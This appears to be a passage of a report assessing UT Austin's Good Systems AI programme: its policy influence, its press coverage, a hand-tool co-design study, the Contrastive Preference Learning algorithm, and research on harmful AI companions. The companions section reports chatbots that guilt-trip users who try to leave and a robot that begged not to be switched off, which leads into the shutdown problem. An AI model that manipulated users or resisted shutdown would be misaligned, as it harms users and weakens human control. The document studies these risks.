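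In FY2024 the city also awarded $99,812 to Lucy Atkinson of the Moody College of Communication for work on multilingual, AI-assisted emergency preparedness. By the end of FY2025, Good Systems had also launched SafeMate, an emergency assistant that draws on federal safety guidance. SafeMate beat other AI models in the team's benchmark tests, but a pilot with local agencies was still in development.

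### Testimony in Texas

Matthew Lease, a professor in the School of Information who leads the Good Systems project on information integrity, opened the first meeting of the Texas House's select committee on AI on April 29, 2024. The committee published an interim report in May. According to UT Austin, the report included several of his recommendations, among them disclosure of training data and human oversight of critical decisions.

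On that account, the report reached at least the second level. It is harder to show that Lease changed it, because many other experts were making similar recommendations at the time and the committee might have reached the same conclusions without him.

An interim report also has no legal force. But a year later Texas passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which the governor signed in June 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The table compares the recommendations UT Austin attributes to Lease with the act's main provisions, as Laake summarized them.

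| Lease's recommendation | Closest main provision of the act |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose the sources of their training data | Government bodies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| High-quality data to avoid bias | A ban on AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Health care providers review AI-generated records |
| Education for an AI-driven economy | None |
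| A comprehensive regulatory framework | Banned uses, enforcement by the attorney general and a programme for testing new systems |

The Texas act overlaps with Lease's proposals mostly in general terms. Lease wanted a regulatory framework and Texas adopted one, but the act's disclosure rule covers whether people are using AI, not what data developers trained it on. The act also limits how local governments can regulate AI, as UT Austin noted in 2026, so it may restrict the kind of city policy that Strover and Greenberg helped Austin develop.

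Fleischmann said that several members of Good Systems testified at hearings on the act. He did not name them or say what they recommended, so this is evidence only that lawmakers consulted them.

Good Systems researchers also advised the legislature less formally. Spencer Schumacher, executive director of its Innovation and Technology Caucus, asked Greenberg and Fleischmann for advice. He reported to Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who chaired the caucus and later wrote the act. Schumacher told UT Austin that "Good Systems has been useful for us" as a counterweight to industry. He argued that companies and consumer groups each have their own bias, while academics are "biased towards the truth". He did not name any clause that came from the researchers' advice.

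### Washington and Europe

In summer 2024, Good Systems joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran to gather outside expertise on AI. That September, Good Systems held a two-day event in Austin with the consulting firms Cantellus Group and Good Tech Advisory. Fuentes spoke at a public roundtable, and local executives then met privately. The participants wrote guidelines on trust and transparency in AI, but a white paper on them was still in development a year later. Sam Baker represented the programme at a consortium meeting in January 2025. UT Austin did not cite any federal standard that the programme had changed.

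Lease, Luis Sentis and Peter Stone were among eight academics who visited the Pentagon in March 2024 and met the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Afterwards, Lease said such discussions were "helpful in shaping our research", which suggests that the military had some influence on the researchers.

The programme had less contact with Europe. Fleischmann recalled that a delegation from the European Parliament came to learn about its approach and called its goals and work "very European", which he took as the highest compliment. The remark suggests that the visitors recognized their own ideas in the programme, but not that they adopted new ones from it.

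### Press coverage

Good Systems reported 24 news articles for FY2024 and 20 for FY2025, though its FY2025 list has 21. Most of the articles came from the university itself.

| Publisher | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside features and mentions | 8 | 8 |
| UT Austin news, including the student newspaper | 6 | 6 |
| Office of the vice president for research | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 21 |

Five of the 16 outside items come from organisations with ties to the programme. The list in UT Austin's *Good Systems Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* includes one from the National Science Foundation, which funds the research, one from the university's alumni magazine and one from KUT, its public radio station. The FY2025 list includes the Austin mayor's newsletter and an article by Johns Hopkins University, a partner. That leaves 11 items over two years, about a quarter of the total.

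Those 11 include pieces in Popular Mechanics, Quartz and the Texas Tribune, so the programme reached readers well beyond the campus. Judging by the headlines, many were about wider news, such as a county's approval of facial recognition or the fight over AI regulation in Texas. Two stories in the Austin American-Statesman covered a robot parade and an AI tutor for the university's students. None of the headlines suggests that a journalist investigated whether Good Systems' work made AI systems better.

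## How does its approach compare with alignment research?

Most Good Systems projects start with people at work or in public places and ask what technology would suit them. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend, usually starts with how the machine learns what to do. Good Systems supports both kinds of work, and its FY2025 publication list includes "Workers Who Care", a study of smart hand tools, and "Contrastive Preference Learning", a paper on an algorithm for training robots and other AI systems.

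### Asking workers what they value

Kenneth Fleischmann, Chelsea McCullough, Tina Lassiter and Sherri Greenberg wrote "Workers Who Care" in collaboration with the City of Austin. They ran interviews, focus groups and co-design workshops with city tradespeople and their supervisors. In co-design workshops, researchers and future users design a tool together. Good Systems does not say in its summary how many people took part.

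The researchers found that workers showed everyday care for one another by mentoring newcomers, maintaining their tools and communicating clearly, and concluded that these habits were essential to safety and efficiency. The resulting tool designs have safety alerts, training simulations and real-time performance feedback, which support workers' skills while leaving the task itself to people.

The features follow fairly loosely from the findings. A simulation could help a mentor teach, but an engineer who had never met a tradesperson might also have thought of safety alerts. The detachable sensor that a worker can own is better evidence that talking to users changed the design, because it addresses a worry about monitoring that no performance test would have revealed. Fleischmann has since suggested interfaces that would let workers add software features without writing code.

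He also gave a practical reason for the method in the August 2026 interview with Good Systems, saying that people probably won't adopt a technology that meets their needs but offends their values. Adoption is therefore a natural test of the tools, but the programme's summary of the study reports no trial in which workers used them on the job.

The same team has looked at narrower groups of users. The papers listed in Good Systems' *Making Smart Tools Work for Everyone* include one on the information needs of deaf welders and another on what welding instructors think of AI in training.

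### Learning from choices

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, a number that measures success. Few people could write down a reward that captures everything they want from a robot, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two behaviours, ask which is better, and use the answers to estimate a reward. They then train a policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions, to earn as much of that reward as possible.

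Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues objected to both steps in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). Two of the seven authors, Brad Knox and Harshit Sikchi, were at UT Austin, and four were at Stanford. The seventh, Scott Niekum, had worked on one of Good Systems' first projects and was by then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

Their first objection is to the standard assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a door, and it doesn't reach the door in either clip. Both clips score zero, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, even if the robot is walking towards the door in one and away from it in the other. Hejna and colleagues assumed instead that people judge by regret, meaning how much worse the robot's actions are than the best ones available.

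The second objection is that reinforcement learning is slow and unstable. The authors avoided it with a known result from a version of the theory that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. In that version, the advantage of an action (its regret with the sign reversed) is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it:

A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a|s)

Here s is the situation, a the action, π\* the best policy and α a constant. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the advantage, and nobody has to estimate a reward. For one comparison, the loss that training reduces is

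L = −ln [ exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻)) ], where S = Σₜ γᵗ α ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

S⁺ is the score of the clip the person preferred, and S⁻ is the score of the rejected clip. The factor γ gives later steps less weight.

In an example with two clips of two steps each, and α and γ set to 1, the policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected clip 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.20 for the preferred clip and 0.30 for the rejected one, so the model gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30), or 40%, and the loss is 0.92. If training changes the products to 0.30 and 0.10, the probability rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29.

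The loss depends only on the ratio of the products, so products of 0.03 and 0.01 also give a loss of 0.29, although such a policy puts most of its probability on actions that nobody has compared. To correct this, the authors multiplied S⁻ by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the loss is 0.72 for products of 0.30 and 0.10 but 1.47 for products of 0.03 and 0.01, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

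Hejna and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, their method finds the best policy for the person's hidden reward if people choose by regret. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, and compared it mainly with P-IQL, which learns a reward first.

| Data | Result against P-IQL |
|---|---|
| Robot's state, few comparisons | Better on 5 of 6 tasks |
| Camera images, few comparisons | About equal on most tasks |
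| Camera images, many comparisons | Better on 4 of 6 tasks, equal on 1 |

Training on images took 10.2 hours, against 16.5 for P-IQL, and the model had 2.1 million parameters, against 9.6 million.

The researchers generated the comparisons in these tests with a model instead of collecting them from people. They had trained the model to succeed every time, and they used regret to decide which clip to label as preferred. The results show how well the method learns when its assumption about people holds, but they cannot show that the assumption is true.

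Results were mixed in a smaller test that used 100 or 500 real human choices per dataset. The new method scored 109.1 to P-IQL's 88.6 on one dataset of a hopping robot, but 48.3 to P-IQL's 71.6 on one of a walking robot. The authors suspected that the walking data did not fit their model because a single person had made the choices by following rules planned in advance.

### How far apart are the two papers?

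| | "Workers Who Care" | "Contrastive Preference Learning" |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Tradespeople and their workplaces | A learning algorithm |
| Where values come from | Conversation and joint design | Choices between two behaviours |
| Standard of success | Tools that fit workers' needs and values | Higher scores with less computing |
| Time horizon | Jobs and tools of the next few years | Any later system that learns from preferences |

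Outside researchers can use a benchmark score to check the algorithm and try to beat it. The hand tools study has no equivalent, and its findings about one city's workforce may not hold for a private contractor's. But its participants could tell the researchers that they were asking the wrong question, for instance by designing a better tool before asking who would own its data. People who can only pick the left or the right clip can't raise that kind of objection.

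Good Systems and alignment research overlap more in funding than in methods. Good Systems pays for the hand tools project, which also received part of the $1 million gift from MITRE. Knox's laboratory has received money from Good Systems, the National Science Foundation, the research offices of the US Army and Navy, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

### The Alignment and Safety theme

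Knox joined Good Systems in 2023 to connect its ethics research with alignment, according to Good Systems' *Three Researchers to Focus on Cross-Cutting Themes in Ethical AI* (2024). He leads Alignment and Safety, one of the themes spanning the six core projects. Good Systems' *Cross-Cutting Themes* lists three parts of the theme's research: a method for designing reward functions, the harmful traits of AI companions, and a recommender system that helps people use their devices as they intend.

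The recommender work shows why Knox cares about the psychology behind an algorithm. He told Wolman (2025), in *Cross-Cutting Edge*, that social media feeds often treat a click as a sign that a user values something. But people also click because they are tempted or do not know what they will get, so the feed fills with things they later regret. His group has also found that people can be guided to judge behaviour the way an algorithm assumes they do. That could make their answers easier to interpret, but it also means adapting people to the algorithm, roughly the reverse of what the hand tools team set out to do.

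Knox's work on AI companions comes closest to combining the two approaches. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors from fields including computer science, law, psychology and English. It examines four traits in detail and another fourteen briefly. For each of the four, it links possible causes to the trait, and the trait to the harm it might do. It defines harm as leaving people worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one.

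One of the four traits is "high attachment anxiety", which means the companion is needy or jealous. A company might produce this trait by training a model to keep users talking, or by training it on text that contains many jealous lovers. Some users also choose such characters. The paper cites an analysis by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who found that popular companions often responded to goodbyes with guilt-tripping or other manipulation. Users might then see their friends less to avoid upsetting the companion. The paper proposes companions that encourage other friendships and don't object when users leave.

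Another trait is that the relationship has no natural end. Some users of the chatbot Replika have felt guilty about deleting it or leaving it idle. Programmed death is a poor solution, since children in the 1990s grieved when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. The paper favors another ending from the toy, in which a well-kept Tamagotchi could find a partner and move out.

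The paper's most original idea for alignment research is the "empathic shutdown problem". Knox and colleagues ask whether people who have grown fond of an AI system would be willing to switch it off, even if they thought it dangerous, whereas researchers have long asked whether the system would let them. They cite a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues in which a small robot begged some participants not to turn it off. Those participants left it on more often than the others, and many of them mentioned compassion.

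The authors want companions, by default, to avoid showing fear or suffering and to say, for example, that they feel no distress when offline. This would weaken the protective instinct. Designers would also need to be confident that the statement is true, and the authors make an exception for designers who believe their system deserves moral consideration.

Almost all of this is hypothesis. The authors included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and took some of their examples from science fiction. They said that most of the causal links are speculative and that randomized trials could test them. The evidence on companions in general is also mixed. In work the authors cite, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, but heavier daily use of chatbots over four weeks was associated with more loneliness.

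### What the Open Philanthropy grant paid for

The $885,000 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded in FY2025 supports the AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI), which Knox leads with the linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Wolman describes AHOI as a two-year effort to connect academic research with the part of the AI safety movement influenced by effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers.

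The AI+Human Objectives Initiative lists 13 faculty members on its website. At least five have worked on Good Systems projects, including Sharon Strover, who studies public cameras, and Min Kyung Lee, who studies how city employees pursue equity goals. The group includes four philosophers and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and few of its members would normally attend the same conferences.

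AHOI's most visible activity so far is a series of talks that began in September 2025. Its website has a page for the talks but none for publications. The companion paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy as a funder of Knox's laboratory, but only two of its authors, Knox and Peter Stone, are AHOI members. It is therefore too early to credit AHOI with a body of research, and much of the initiative's two years will have passed by the time Good Systems ends.

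### Comparison with Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known university alignment programmes. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $11,955,246 to CHAI over five years, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The grant renewed one from 2016 and was for research and student training on the potential risks of advanced AI.

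That is about $2.4 million a year from one funder. If AHOI's $885,000 covers its two years, it gets about $440,000 a year, less than a fifth as much. This is the fairest financial comparison available because both sums come from the same funder and pay for alignment work.

Good Systems' own total of $21 million is larger than CHAI's grant, but it is the sum of many awards, most of them to individual researchers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CHAI's is a single grant to a centre that may have other income.

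Paper counts would be no easier to compare, because a fair count for CHAI would have to include every work that credits its support, whatever the subject. Even then, one paper with seven authors at three universities could count in full for each university.

Alignment research and Good Systems also gain influence in different ways. A company can adopt an algorithm directly from a paper, and RLHF has become a key step in training large language models. Knox, who describes his early work as "pioneering" RLHF in the Future of Life Institute's *Brad Knox*, did that work before joining Good Systems. Influencing a city requires someone to attend its meetings, as Strover and Greenberg did in Austin. No common unit exists for comparing the influence of a training method with that of a council resolution.

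At least one Good Systems paper builds directly on work by Berkeley's alignment researchers. The paper, by Knox and colleagues, is about human feelings and takes the shutdown problem as its starting point. For the original problem, it cites "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper whose authors include Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI.

### The argument between ethics and safety

Researchers who worry about AI's present harms disagree with those who worry about future catastrophe, and their disagreement applies to Good Systems. People often describe the whole debate about AI as a fight between these two groups, but McQue's guide for the US broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), rejects that division and describes a range of competing voices.

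Safety researchers can object that the programme does not address the largest risks. None of the six core projects is mainly about whether people could keep control of a highly capable AI system, and making a drill smarter does little to prevent misalignment in such systems. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Knox says he fears the consequences of misalignment as systems become more capable and act more independently.

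Fleischmann in effect replies that unglamorous AI already runs people's lives. His example is delivery workers who take instructions from an algorithm they cannot question. This is a good reason to study such systems, but it does not answer the objection, because fixing them would not make a much more powerful system safe.

The empathic shutdown problem is a better reply. Even if an engineer builds a machine that never resists being switched off, its users, or the company that profits from it, may refuse to switch it off. Control therefore depends on people and institutions as well as code. So far, though, the argument rests on a plausible hypothesis and the case of a small robot that begged not to be switched off.

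Critics of alignment researchers, in turn, say they neglect the question of whose values count. "Contrastive Preference Learning" is open to this criticism because its proof assumes one expert with one hidden reward. If two groups wanted different things and a developer pooled their choices, the group that supplied more comparisons would have more influence on the policy, and the developer could not tell from the loss function that the groups had disagreed. The method also does not specify who chooses the raters or what the finished system is for.

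Knox takes a broader view of alignment. He told Good Systems in 2024 that the problem also connects to research on people as individuals, groups and cultures, and the companion paper lists commercial incentives among the causes of harm. Alignment researchers can also reply that choosing the right values is not enough, because someone still has to get a machine to act on them, which a focus group cannot do.

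Co-design also leaves open the question of whose values count. The hand tools team chose whom to invite, and its participants included both workers and supervisors, who may want different things from a device that records performance. The researchers still had to decide who should control the data. They chose the workers, which is easy to defend, but an employer who buys the tools may choose differently.

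Wolman's article discusses Good Systems' alignment work, but it appeared on the programme's own website, and the two researchers he quotes, Knox and Stone, belong to Good Systems.
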